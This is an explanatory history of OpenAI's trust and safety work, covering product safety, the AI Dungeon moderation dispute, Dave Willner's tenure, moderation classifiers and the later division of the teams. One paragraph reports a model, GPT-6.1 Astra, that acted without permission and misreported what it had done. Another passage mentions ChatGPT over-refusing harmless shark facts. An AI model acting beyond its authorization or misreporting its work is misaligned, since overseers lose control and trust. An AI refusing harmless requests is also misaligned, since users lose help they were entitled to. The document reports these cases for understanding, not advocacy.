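# Trust and safety leadership at OpenAI, from the first product safety team to December 2026

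## What trust and safety covers, and who did it at OpenAI before 2022

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. It has sold access to its language models, programs that generate text, since 2020. Some of its staff have since had to decide what customers may do with the models, find the people who break the rules, and act on what they find. Internet companies call this work trust and safety. OpenAI first called it product safety, and Steven Adler led it in the spring of 2021. Dave Willner joined in February 2022 to head trust and safety and left in July 2023, after which the company divided the work among several teams. The public record is much less clear about who was responsible for it after that.

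### One case, from rule to appeal

An invented case shows the steps. A man asks a chatbot for twenty messages to send to a former partner, each more frightening than the last. Months earlier, the staff who write product policy had updated the usage policies, the company's published list of forbidden uses, to ban content meant to harass, threaten or bully a person. They had also settled some borderline cases, deciding for example that a novelist may write a threatening letter for a character.

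A classifier, a model that labels text, gives the conversation a score of 0.8 out of 1 for harassment. Conversations that score above a set threshold go to a human reviewer. A threshold of 0.5 would catch some real threats that 0.9 misses, but it would also send reviewers much more fiction. Here the reviewer opens the conversation, sees a real name and a phone number, and bans the account. If the messages had suggested that the man was about to attack the woman, investigators would have taken over the case and might have reported him to the police. The man appeals, saying that he was writing a play. A second reviewer upholds the ban because the phone number doesn't fit that explanation. If the story had been true, the reviewer would have restored the account, and the people who tune the classifier could have learned from the false alarm.

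OpenAI's research groups would address the same problem in other ways, mostly before the man had typed anything. Fortune (2025) defined alignment as the process of keeping AI working toward human goals and values. Alignment researchers would study how to train a model to do what its developers intend, even when a request takes a form nobody foresaw. Safety Systems, which works on safeguards and safety evaluations for models OpenAI releases, would measure how often a new model writes the threats when testers ask in many different ways. Preparedness assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm, so it would have little involvement in this case unless the man had asked for help growing a pathogen.

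Such work can concern a model's own behavior rather than rule-breaking by users. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become worse on deception and on seeking authorization, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. The model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. Pearl was summarizing a Wall Street Journal report that drew on an interview with Saachi Jain, the head of Safety Systems.

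In practice the groups overlap. If researchers train the model to refuse the man's request, the refusal enforces the harassment rule, and no reviewer sees the case. Adler described a similar shift in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a May 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. At first, developers had to wrap OpenAI's content filter around the model and regenerate any output that failed; later, OpenAI put more of the safety behavior into the models. Adler's own career also spanned the groups. After product safety, he led the deployment of GPT-4 and then, with his colleague Rosie Campbell, the company's evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Other work still belongs only to trust and safety. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, describes the company's continuing work to "detect, block, and report abuse."

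### Vetting the first customers

In June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text it receives. Customers used it through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. Many of the people typing were therefore customers of those companies, and OpenAI could control them only indirectly, through the companies.

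OpenAI said in its launch announcement that developers had to request a place in a private beta, and that each application then had to pass a mandatory "production review" before going live. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported the proposed use, how open-ended and how risky the application was, what the developer would do about misuse, and who the end users were. The company considered an application especially prone to misuse if it let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, and it suggested remedies such as length limits, content filters, active monitoring and a human in the loop. It promised to cut off applications that caused harm through harassment, spam or deception, or that had too few guardrails against misuse by their users.

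On the form, OpenAI asked for a LinkedIn profile, a video demonstration of the application and plans for growth, according to Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers. Published guidelines helped, but OpenAI judged every application case by case, so developers had to apply to find out whether it would allow theirs, as Packt's *Understanding use case guidelines* warned. A reply on OpenAI's developer forum put the threshold for review at more than five people, including internal teams and beta testers.

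The review covered applications but could not cover what people later typed into them, which was a great deal by the following spring. In March 2021, OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* reported more than 300 applications and an average output of 4.5 billion words a day, or an average of up to 15 million words per application.

Adler had joined in December 2020 to manage the product safety processes. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the company then had about 180 people, about 30 of them on the "applied" team that dealt with products. Within about a week, his manager, Mira Murati, called to tell him that a group of colleagues was leaving to found Anthropic, now a rival. Adler had expected a good part of his job to be diplomacy between that group and those who stayed. He understood, secondhand by his own account, that they disagreed less about selling AI at all than about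 selling it too early, partly because the company lacked the technical means to control how customers used it.

Adler's description of what he found fits that complaint. The terms of service ruled out certain uses, such as illegal surveillance, but OpenAI had no content policy, meaning no rules on what the text itself could contain. It also lacked good classifiers, and engineers' time was scarce. The existing content filter was, in Adler's words, "really, really inaccurate," and one of his first projects was to recalibrate the scores at which it flagged a text. This somewhat improved adherence to the rules and reduced the obstacles for customers.

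### AI Dungeon

One customer, the Utah startup Latitude, tested these arrangements in the spring of 2021. In its text adventure, AI Dungeon, the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude launched the game in December 2019 on an older OpenAI model and moved it to GPT-3 in July 2020. According to Tom Simonite's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Wired, 2021), OpenAI used the game in its marketing and said it had more than 20,000 players a day. OpenAI also required most customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude. The exemption is hard to understand, because AI Dungeon was about as open-ended as an application could be by OpenAI's own published test.

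Nick Walton, Latitude's co-founder, acknowledged the game's sexual content within days of the launch. In the early months, players reported that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional "safe mode." In February 2021, Walton told Utah Business that the company was still looking for ways to constrain the AI but had no intention of policing players' stories.

Adler gave his account of what followed in an October 2025 opinion piece for The New York Times, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. While leading product safety, he wrote, he "discovered a crisis": the game's stories were turning into sexual fantasies, including encounters involving children and violent abductions, and sometimes the AI had started them itself. Adler was recalling these events four years later, after leaving OpenAI in late 2024, and was arguing against its plan to allow erotica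 for adults. OpenAI's statement to Wired in 2021 supports the core of his account. The company said a new monitoring system had revealed players prompting stories of sexual encounters involving children.

Latitude later gave a different account in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*. It wrote that it had itself learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and that it had started the conversation with OpenAI. Both accounts may be true, since Latitude was writing about published stories and OpenAI's monitoring may have found private ones. The reports from 2021 suggest that it was OpenAI that pressed for action, though Wired was relaying OpenAI's own version.

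Adler also wrote that one analysis had found more than 30 percent of players' conversations to be "explicitly lewd." The phrase and figure match the *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021), by a pseudonymous security researcher with no role at OpenAI. The researcher had found a flaw that exposed unpublished stories, and used it to download all 343,000 adventures created from April 15 to the start of April 19, which contained 12 million actions. Latitude confirmed the intrusion in AI Dungeon's *2021 API Vulnerability*. The researcher then excluded the AI's text, multiplayer games, opening prompts, copied adventures and any adventures beyond a user's first five. That left 188,000 adventures and 3.9 million actions that players had typed.

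| What a player had typed at least once | Adventures | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| A word with only a lewd use ("explicit") | 59,100 | 31.4% |
| Any such word, or one that can be lewd or innocent ("NSFW") | 87,300 | 46.3% |

The 31 percent is a share of stories, and one listed word was enough for a long story to count. It does not measure how much of the text was sexual or how many stories involved children, and none of these accounts gives a figure for the latter. The researcher considered the 31 percent a lower bound because the word list was incomplete. The count also left out the AI's own writing, which would tend to make it too low as a measure of what the game produced.

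### The filters and the readers

OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Wired that some content moderation decisions are difficult, "but not this one." According to Latitude, OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit depictions of child sexual exploitation, which Latitude supported. Latitude said OpenAI then gave it a choice between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked sex between adults and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude believed it might lose access to the model if it did neither.

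It built its own filter and turned it on on April 26 without telling players, who began to get an error message in place of the next part of their story. It explained the ​change a day later. The filter blocked references to an "8-year-old laptop." Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* described a flagged story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, and a player whose character, a mother, could not hug her children goodbye before work. Players also posted screenshots of material that the filter should have caught but missed.

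Many of them were angrier that people were reading their private stories. Latitude, which had 20 employees, explained that a reviewer who confirmed a flag might then look through the user's other stories. Walton told Vice that this happened in "very few cases." Latitude later wrote that OpenAI's rules had required it to moderate by hand, that its first filters had also automatically banned some players by mistake, and that it ended manual review in August 2021.

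OpenAI also had people reading players' stories. On May 27 Latitude learned that somebody had posted about 100 passages from the stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*, the person who posted them was a contractor at Taskup, a firm used by OpenAI's data-labeling supplier. The contractor was labeling text for a classifier that OpenAI badly needed, one that could better identify sexual content involving children. Latitude wrote that OpenAI had shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission, and that the disclosure to players was delayed partly because OpenAI insisted on approving all communications.

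Banning a user over a passage makes sense only if the user wrote it, and with a generative model that can be hard to tell. AI Dungeon ran on a fine-tuned model, which had been given extra training on a smaller set of texts, in this case adventure stories. Players found unsafe material in those texts. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, but the stories still included unsafe material, and after further review Latitude concluded that OpenAI's base model contained unsafe data too. As a result, it wrote in the AI Dungeon statement, some players lost their accounts over content they had not written. Latitude did not explain how it had examined OpenAI's data, and by then it had changed suppliers and had reason to spread the blame. But the claim is plausible. Wired noted that such models learn from billions of words scraped from the web, some of them unfit for minors, and Adler agrees that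 the AI sometimes initiated the scenes.

By early May, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Wired that Latitude had to use OpenAI's filtering technology. In August the two companies reached a compromise, quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*. When an input tripped OpenAI's filter, Latitude's own models would answer it, though more slowly, and the player could carry on. Latitude has since gone further and, according to AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, does not flag, suspend or ban anyone for private single-player content. It limits what the AI will generate instead.

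### What OpenAI had, and lacked, by late 2021

Adler wrote that, after months of debate, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses of its models altogether. The ban appears in the November 18, 2021 announcement in which OpenAI (2021) dropped the waitlist for GPT-3 and opened sign-up to developers in supported countries. The announcement listed nine forbidden categories of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult, political, spam, deception and malware. OpenAI now had public rules about text as well as uses, eleven months after Adler had arrived to find no content policy.

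Adler and OpenAI gave somewhat different reasons for the ban on adult content. In his opinion piece, Adler mainly cited users' intense emotional attachment to chatbots and the danger to people with mental health problems, and added that the company lacked the tools to manage erotic use safely. In its announcement, OpenAI gave only a technical reason, that its system could not "reliably discern harmful from acceptable use," and said it might allow some adult content later. The worry about users' wellbeing was probably real at the time, even if the company did not publish it. Adler told The Cognitive Revolution in May 2025, five months before the erotica plan became public, that staff in the early days had debated AI companions and their use by people in distress. He may still be attributing some concerns from 2025 to 2021.

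OpenAI relaxed the first of the two gates when it dropped the waitlist. The announcement still mentioned reviewing applications before they went live, but IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* said it was unclear whether OpenAI would continue to review each project, or how it planned to police a service now open to far more people.

OpenAI's detection tools lagged behind its rules. It offered developers a free general filter and was still testing filters for particular categories with some customers. The moderation API, which Adler's later work led to, did not yet exist. Much of the enforcement fell to developers, who had to run the filter and deal with their own users, as Latitude had done with 20 employees. The announcement mentioned monitoring for misuse but set out no penalties for individual users and no way to appeal. None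 of these accounts names a head of trust and safety at OpenAI before Willner. The closest equivalent was Adler, who ran product safety.

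## Dave Willner's tenure and departure, February 2022 to July 2023

Dave Willner started at Facebook in 2008 by helping users reset their passwords, then joined its original team of moderators and wrote the company's first systematic content policies, according to *Dave Willner*, a short biography from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. He left in 2013, and from 2015 to 2021 he built and worked on Airbnb's community policy team. He then consulted for OpenAI before becoming its first head of trust and safety. The Verge's *OpenAI loses its trust and safety leader* also mentions that he headed trust and safety at Otter, a childcare startup.

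Dave Willner started his post at OpenAI in February 2022, according to *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (Reuters, 2023). That was three months after the company dropped the waitlist for GPT-3 and nine months before it released ChatGPT. OpenAI mostly dealt with developers who had their own users when he arrived, but by the time he left, it also had to police a very large number of direct users.

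### What the team did

Willner described the work in 2023 on Trust in Tech, the podcast of the Integrity Institute, an organization of people who do this kind of work at internet companies. He appeared with Todor Markov, an OpenAI researcher who built moderation tools for ChatGPT and GPT-4. Sahar Massachi, the institute's co-founder, helped to interview them and wrote an account of the conversation, Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*

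After the episode, Integrity Institute's *GPT4*, Massachi was convinced that the two did much the same job as their counterparts at social networks. They weighed trade-offs, checked quality and planned for users who would try to get around whatever they built. They monitored users' prompts and the text the models produced, but found it more useful to think about bad actors and bad behavior. Some of the work was urgent and unglamorous. Massachi's example was that somebody had to stop DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, from drawing penises on the day it launched.

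Massachi also counted alignment research as the same kind of work, because it too involves trade-offs and incentives. Willner later made a more technical case for this in a talk at Harvard on March 21, 2024, which Iyer (2024) published almost in full in *Transcript*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people grade a chatbot's answers, and the training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those they graded well. The graders are therefore sorting text by a standard, as moderators do, and they make the same mistakes. Willner said that ChatGPT at first refused to give facts about sharks, because OpenAI had trained it to treat violence as bad and it did so far too broadly. No user has done anything wrong in such a case, so a moderation team can't correct the error by reviewing accounts, and somebody has to change the training instead.

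A social network mostly judges what its users write, but a chatbot company's own model writes half of the conversation, so the company can also change what the model will say. Answering questions at Harvard in *moderating AI and moderating with AI*, Willner (2024) played down the novelty of the material, since people with Photoshop could already make any picture that an AI can. He thought the difference was in the testing. In red teaming, testers try to get a model to do something its makers have taught it not to do, and they may spend many turns persuading or bullying it, which has no equivalent in evading a social network's filters.

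### From a written rule to a decision

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest description of how OpenAI automated its rules in this period. Steven Adler, who had led product safety, was one of its eight authors. Willner is not listed as an author or mentioned in the acknowledgments, so the paper is evidence of how the company worked while he was there, not of what he contributed.

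The researchers first divided undesired text into five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. They split some of these by severity. Within sexual content, for example, they separated material involving minors from depictions of other illegal acts and from ordinary erotica, and they allowed medical and educational material.

Next, hired annotators labeled examples. If the instructions were vague, annotators used their own judgment and their labels conflicted, which made it harder to train the model. The researchers therefore met regularly to discuss borderline cases and disagreements, and added definitions and examples to the instructions.

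The researchers had trouble finding enough examples to label. Only 0.04 percent of a sample of users' prompts involved self-harm, so annotators reading prompts at random would have spent nearly all their time on harmless text. The researchers instead used their latest classifier to help choose what annotators read. It scored a large batch of real traffic with personal details masked. They then drew some texts at random, some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. In an experiment that selected about 2,000 texts per round, this method found roughly 800 per round that broke at least one rule (40 percent), compared with about 70 (3.4 percent) for random selection.

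The rarity of violations also complicated the checking of labels. An annotator who marked every text as free of self-harm would agree with an auditor almost every time and still be useless. Auditors instead checked, for each category, ten texts that annotators had marked as violations and ten that the classifier considered likely violations. They then calculated an F1 score, which combines two measures:

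- Precision (P) is the share of flagged texts that really break the rule.
- Recall (R) is the share of rule-breaking texts that get flagged.

The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. A labeler who flags nothing has a recall of zero and gets no credit for correctly leaving all the harmless texts unflagged.

The trained classifier gave each text eight scores, one for each of the five categories and three severe subcategories. An early version had learned some bad shortcuts and rated the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The researchers added 69,000 artificial examples, some of which applied the same insult to a group of people and to an object such as a black blanket, so that the model could not rely on the word "black." The score for detecting hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551 on their main measure of accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1. Some bias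 remained, and the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score.

People still have to decide what score warrants action and what the penalty should be. The sentence "I will kill you" counts as violence under the researchers' categories, though they acknowledged that it might be fine in a story. They therefore claimed only that classifiers could reduce some misuse when paired with "fair and robust enforcement practices."

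OpenAI released the classifier to developers as the Moderation endpoint on August 10, 2022 (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *New and improved content moderation tooling*). Developers could use it for free to check text generated through OpenAI's API. The endpoint supplied much of what the company had lacked at the end of 2021, but OpenAI held back the harassment category for further work, and only about 5 percent of the training examples were not in English.

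### Giving the rules to GPT-4

A classifier of this kind is trained on labeled examples rather than on the rule itself. If the policy changes, people have to label new examples, tens of thousands by Willner's estimate, and train it again. He told the Harvard audience that OpenAI staff got access to GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its public release, and that one of the first things they tried was having it apply a written policy directly. Within a week or two, he and a couple of engineers had it matching his own decisions more than 90 percent of the time.

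This is the most specific technical work at OpenAI credited to Willner in these sources, and the account comes from Willner himself. The figure measures agreement with one expert. Willner did not say how many texts they tried or how hard the cases were, so the figure can't be compared with the earlier classifier's scores.

OpenAI published a fuller method on August 15, 2023, in *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation*. For example, a policy might ban advice on breaking into cars. Policy experts first label a small set of examples and mark a question from a driver who has locked the keys inside as allowed. GPT-4 then labels the same examples using only the policy text, and marks the driver's question as a violation. The experts ask it for its reasoning, add the missing exception for owners to the policy, and run the test again. Once they are satisfied, they can use GPT-4's labels to train a much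 smaller model that is practical to run on heavy traffic.

OpenAI said this cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours. Lilian Weng, Vik Goel and Andrea Vallone wrote the post and thanked Willner and four other people in it, but did not say what he had done.

OpenAI's test results were weaker than its headline claim. The company told Semafor, for *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, that GPT-4 did better than moderators with light training but worse than experienced ones. Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* called some of the claims "perhaps somewhat questionable" and warned against expecting AI to solve the problem. Still, the comparison with lightly trained moderators matters because they do much of this work. Willner said people on Airbnb's outsourced trust and safety teams stayed about nine months on average. The tests also used GPT-4,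 which is now several generations old.

### The departure

Willner announced on LinkedIn on Thursday, July 20, 2023, that he was leaving the post. TheWrap's *OpenAI's Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role* gave the day as Thursday, while Reuters gave it as Friday. Thursday is very likely right, because Reuters published its story from Stockholm at 3:59 a.m. New York time on Friday, which was 12:59 a.m. in California.

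Willner gave his family as the reason for leaving. He wrote that OpenAI and his children were both going through an intense phase, and that recent months had shown him he would "have to prioritize one or the other." He planned to spend the summer teaching his children to swim and ride bikes, and he also wanted to help smaller companies and people early in their careers. The Verge quoted him as saying that he decided after a "moment of clarity" that followed his attendance at TrustCon, a conference for trust and safety professionals. He hoped that explaining his choice publicly would make it seem more normal.

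OpenAI told Reuters that Willner would advise it until the end of the year and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would manage the team in the meantime. The company called his work "foundational" in putting its safety commitments into practice.

A week before Willner's post, the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into whether OpenAI had harmed consumers, including through false information and its collection of data. On July 21, the day after the post, OpenAI and other AI companies announced voluntary commitments with the White House on security, research into discrimination and the marking of AI-generated content. The Decoder ran its story as *As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI's trust and safety head steps down*, and TheWrap noted that Willner's post did not address the investigation. The outlets mentioned these events alongside his departure, but none offered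 evidence that the investigation had anything to do with it or reported a dispute between him and the company.

OpenAI's later dealings with Willner are also consistent with an amicable departure. The company thanked him in its August post on GPT-4 and later gave in-kind support to his research on moderation models. A private disagreement is possible, as with any resignation, but his own explanation is the only one supported by evidence.

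### The case he made at Harvard

By March 2024, Willner was a fellow at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. He told the Harvard audience that people argue too much about which values should govern online speech and too little about whether anyone can apply a rule consistently. At Facebook, he said, twelve full-time employees had spent a year reporting child sexual abuse material to the US clearinghouse for such reports. When the company asked them to decide independently which items to report, they agreed only about 40 percent of the time. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, moderators told to remove anything "sexually explicit" took down photographs of people kissing and holding hands.

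These are one man's recollections, but they bear directly on the classifiers described above, which learn from human labels and reproduce their inconsistencies. Willner estimated that moderators can't hold more than five or six pages of rules in mind, and said that after a while they stop consulting even those. A language model can process the whole policy each time it judges a text. It doesn't get bored, and it spares people from looking at the worst material. Policy writers can also change a sentence and see at once which decisions change. Willner compared the older way of drafting rules to astrology, because writers had to guess how thousands of moderators would react to their wording.

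Willner was less convincing on explanations. A model can print a reason for each decision, and he thought it didn't matter whether the model had really reasoned, as long as the answer showed a policy writer which sentence to fix. He recalled that one such answer had changed his mind about a case. This is a fair defense when the reader is a policy writer, but a banned user who appeals has a stronger claim to know the actual grounds for the decision, and a plausible reason written on request may not provide them.

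Willner acknowledged that models make mistakes and have biases, though he considered a fixed set of biases easier to study than those of a workforce that changes every nine months. Models can also invent things, though they do so less when given the policy text with each decision. Some posts can't be judged from their text alone. If one person calls another an elephant, the word might mean old, fat, wise or Republican, and only the two of them know which. Willner compared using GPT-4 for moderation to driving a Ferrari to the grocery store, and said judging images cost even more. He also said governments could use the same tools for censorship and surveillance. He expected people to keep overseeing the systems by checking quality instead of labeling posts one by one.

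A law professor in the audience raised a more fundamental objection, that applying a rule involves value judgments at every step, so there may be no correct answer for a machine to find. Courts can still settle disputes, the professor argued, because people accept the process as legitimate. Willner conceded the point about legitimacy and suggested that models might help gather the public's views on what the rules should be. But he maintained that carrying out instructions is also a skill, which an organization can do well or badly. Both can be right, but better sorting does not give a company more authority over what its users may say. Willner predicted that people would fight more about values as the sorting improved.

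Willner also said that the rules most companies publish are "basically like PR" for much more detailed internal ones. If that was true of OpenAI, its published usage policies give only a partial picture of enforcement. He also thought that regulators were paying too much attention to long-term dangers, such as biological weapons, and too little to present ones, such as openly available image models that can produce sexual images of children.

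### Zentropi and CoPE

At Stanford, Willner worked with Samidh Chakrabarti, who had run civic integrity at Meta, on a cheaper replacement for the Ferrari. They later founded Zentropi, which makes moderation tools. Its model, CoPE, takes a written policy and a piece of text and returns a single character, 1 or 0, to indicate whether the policy covers the text. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe the model in *CoPE*, to which the two founders contributed equally.

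They trained it to follow the policy it was given rather than a general sense of what is offensive. To do this, they wrote several policies on the same subject, from very permissive to very strict, and labeled the same texts under each. An insult might violate one hate-speech policy and be acceptable under another, so a model that ignored the policy would often be wrong.

The method works only if each policy is clear. The team had a language model paraphrase every draft, then used SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, to label texts under both versions. Where the labels differed, the wording was probably ambiguous, and people reviewed only those cases. They revised the wording and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9.

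CoPE has 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, which the team put at about 1 percent of the size of the leading models. It runs on a single graphics processor. The team compared it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| Test | CoPE, F1 | GPT-4o, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, team's own test | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, public Ethos dataset | 84% | 84% |
| Incivility | 90% | 75% |
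| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

These results are strong for such a small model, but the team's own tests probably favor CoPE. The test texts and policies were new to the model, but they came from the same people and labeling process as its training data. CoPE had no lead on Ethos, which other researchers built. The team tested CoPE only in English and did not systematically check whether it treats demographic groups differently.

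Harassment was CoPE's weakest category and had been one of the harder ones for OpenAI in 2022. Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was their data or the subject itself. Willner's elephant suggests it was the subject, since whether a remark is harassment often depends on the history between two people. GPT-4o failed differently. Everything it flagged was harassment, but it found only 17 percent of the cases.

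CoPE also lacks the ability to give reasons for its decisions, a feature Willner had praised at Harvard, but the team plans to add explanations. By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI had released its own open model, gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes any written policy and writes out its reasoning before labeling a text.

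## The abandoned search for a successor and the division of the team, July 2023 to August 2025

When Willner left for family reasons, Mira Murati took direct charge of the trust and safety team. OpenAI told Reuters that it was looking for a "technically-skilled lead" to replace him. Willner had spent his career writing policy and running policy teams, so the company may have wanted a different kind of leader. Murati knew the work from managing Adler in 2020, but she was also chief technology officer. According to Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024), the board also made her interim chief executive when it briefly ousted Sam Altman in November 2023. She resigned from OpenAI in September 2024, but it is unclear when she stopped managing the team.

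The search for a permanent head seems to have ended soon after Altman's return. Woo and Palazzolo (2023) wrote in *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom*, a report for the technology news site The Information, that the company appeared to have "quietly abandoned" it. This was their conclusion, and OpenAI had made no announcement. The reporters also wrote that OpenAI had overhauled how it kept disinformation and offensive content out of its products.

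The article almost certainly dates from December 2023. It refers to the 2024 elections as "next year's elections," and a news aggregator dates it to December 18. The Information's list of Palazzolo's stories has it a few entries above one about OpenAI's deal with the publisher Axel Springer, which was also December news. The Social Science Research Council lists the article under January 10, 2024, but that is probably when the council added it to its collection.

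### Did three teams replace trust and safety?

In *OpenAI split its trust and safety team*, The Verge summarized the report without the reporters' hedge about the search and wrote that OpenAI was replacing the division with three teams: Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. This account is misleading about both the timing and the work.

Lilian Weng was already head of Safety Systems when The Verge quoted her on content moderation in August 2023, a month after Willner left. On October 26, in a document for a British government summit on AI safety, OpenAI (2023) described Safety Systems as part of its existing work and the other two teams as new. OpenAI therefore did not create the three teams to fill the gap left by a failed search. It may have moved trust and safety staff into them in December, but no public list shows who went where.

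Superalignment could not have taken over much of the old work. Its goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of nearly human ability, as a step toward controlling AI smarter than people. OpenAI gave the team four years and a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by June 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024.

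The Preparedness team's work was a little closer to trust and safety's. Under the framework that OpenAI (2023) published on December 18, the team was to score models on four kinds of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and a model's ability to act on its own. Persuasion overlaps with disinformation, which had been trust and safety's concern. But the score measured what a model could do, so a model would rate "medium" if its writing was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and "high" if it could sway opinion across a country. The team planned to use observed misuse as evidence for its scores, but someone still had to find the misuse and ban the accounts.

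Safety Systems was the only one of the three that dealt mainly with products people were already using. Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) said the team dealt with the risks of current tools. But OpenAI's October document covered how the company policed users in a separate passage. OpenAI wrote there that it investigated proactively, monitored its systems, checked incoming reports of abuse, and was expanding its operations to respond faster. It did not name the team that did this.

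### Where each task went

Policy staff wrote the rules, as they had in OpenAI's August 2023 method for moderating with GPT-4. In January 2024, when OpenAI described its preparations for that year's elections, it listed policy separately from Safety Systems, and its later job advertisements refer to a Product Policy team. OpenAI also has a model policy team, which writes the Model Spec, a document on how the models should behave. An instruction on how a model should answer a request for a threatening letter belongs in the Model Spec, whereas a ban on harassing people belongs in the usage policies.

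Fairly good evidence suggests that classifiers went to Safety Systems. Weng was the first-named author of the post on moderating with GPT-4. In an undated advertisement, *Research Engineer/Scientist*, OpenAI also sought someone to develop moderation models for a team called Safety Reasoning Research. The advertisements also mention an Integrity team as a partner of the operations staff and investigators. They do not describe its work or name its head, so it may have been responsible for some of the detection tools.

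An operations team reviewed ordinary accounts, and investigators handled serious misuse. The investigators had their own team early on. OpenAI's January 2024 election statement mentions "threat intelligence," and by May 2024 the company was advertising for a *Technical Investigator, Threat Intelligence* on a team called Intelligence and Investigations. The team was to look especially for new types of abuse so that other teams could write policies and build safeguards against them.

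It is hardest to tell who was responsible for contact with the police. OpenAI's job description for a *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* on its emergency response team lists "law enforcement response" among several useful backgrounds. The company wanted its *Abuse Investigator* to handle urgent threats to life with its policy, legal and integrity teams, and to brief senior leaders. Both posts could involve referring a case to law enforcement, but neither description makes clear who decides to do so.

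### Weng and Heidecke

Before joining OpenAI in 2018, Weng worked in engineering and data science at Facebook, Dropbox and Affirm. She therefore fits the description of a "technically-skilled lead," although OpenAI never announced her as Willner's successor. In July 2024, OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Madry, the head of Preparedness, and Weng took over that team too, according to Rafieyan in *Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety at OpenAI*. For a few months she led both of the surviving teams from The Verge's list.

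Weng left later in 2024 and helped found Thinking Machines Lab, Murati's new company. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst, succeeded Weng as head of Safety Systems, according to WIRED. He still held the post in April 2025, when the Singapore Conference on AI's *Johannes Heidecke* (2025) listed him as a contributor, and he kept it until 2026.

In April 2025 a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that several teams now shared the work of Preparedness (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). The Safety Advisory Group, a committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, oversaw the decisions, and its leadership was to rotate every year. OpenAI later denied having disbanded the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

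Weng and Heidecke were probably responsible for the technical part of Willner's old job, the classifiers and the safeguards built into models. But none of these sources shows that either of them ran the usage policies, the review of accounts or the investigators, so calling them heads of trust and safety would overstate their role.

### The operations teams

Job advertisements are the best public evidence about the people who review accounts, though a company may advertise for a team it has not yet built. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Lead Global Safety Response Operations*, online by August 2025, places a Trust & Safety Operations team within the Support organization, which helps customers. The name "trust and safety" was still in use, but it now applied to only one part of the work it had once covered.

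| Post | Where OpenAI placed it | Main work | Experience sought | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, Global Safety Response Operations | Support | Run daily enforcement and manage contractors | 8 years or more | Not given |
| Global Safety Response Operations Analyst | User Operations | Resolve urgent cases, in shifts | 5 years or more | $189,000–$210,000 |
| Senior Operations Analyst | Trust & Safety | Design ways to handle new risks | 8 years or more | $252,000–$335,000 |
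| Abuse Investigator | Intelligence & Investigations | Investigate violent and terrorist misuse | 12 years or more | $288,000–$425,000 |

The lead was to manage OpenAI's own analysts and outside contractors in the Americas, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia. Besides enforcing the rules, the team labeled training examples for models and checked the quality of decisions. "Over time," the lead would turn the team into a 24-hour response operation. OpenAI evidently did not yet have a complete one, although it had written more than a year earlier that over a hundred million users relied on its safety teams (OpenAI, 2024).

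In a later advertisement for an analyst, the company described round-the-clock coverage as already in place. Analysts worked nights, weekends and holidays, and took the cases that most needed human judgment. When a case depended on a difficult reading of policy or law, the analyst managed it as an incident. Analysts were also expected to look for patterns across cases and report them to the people responsible for policy, detection and the models' behavior.

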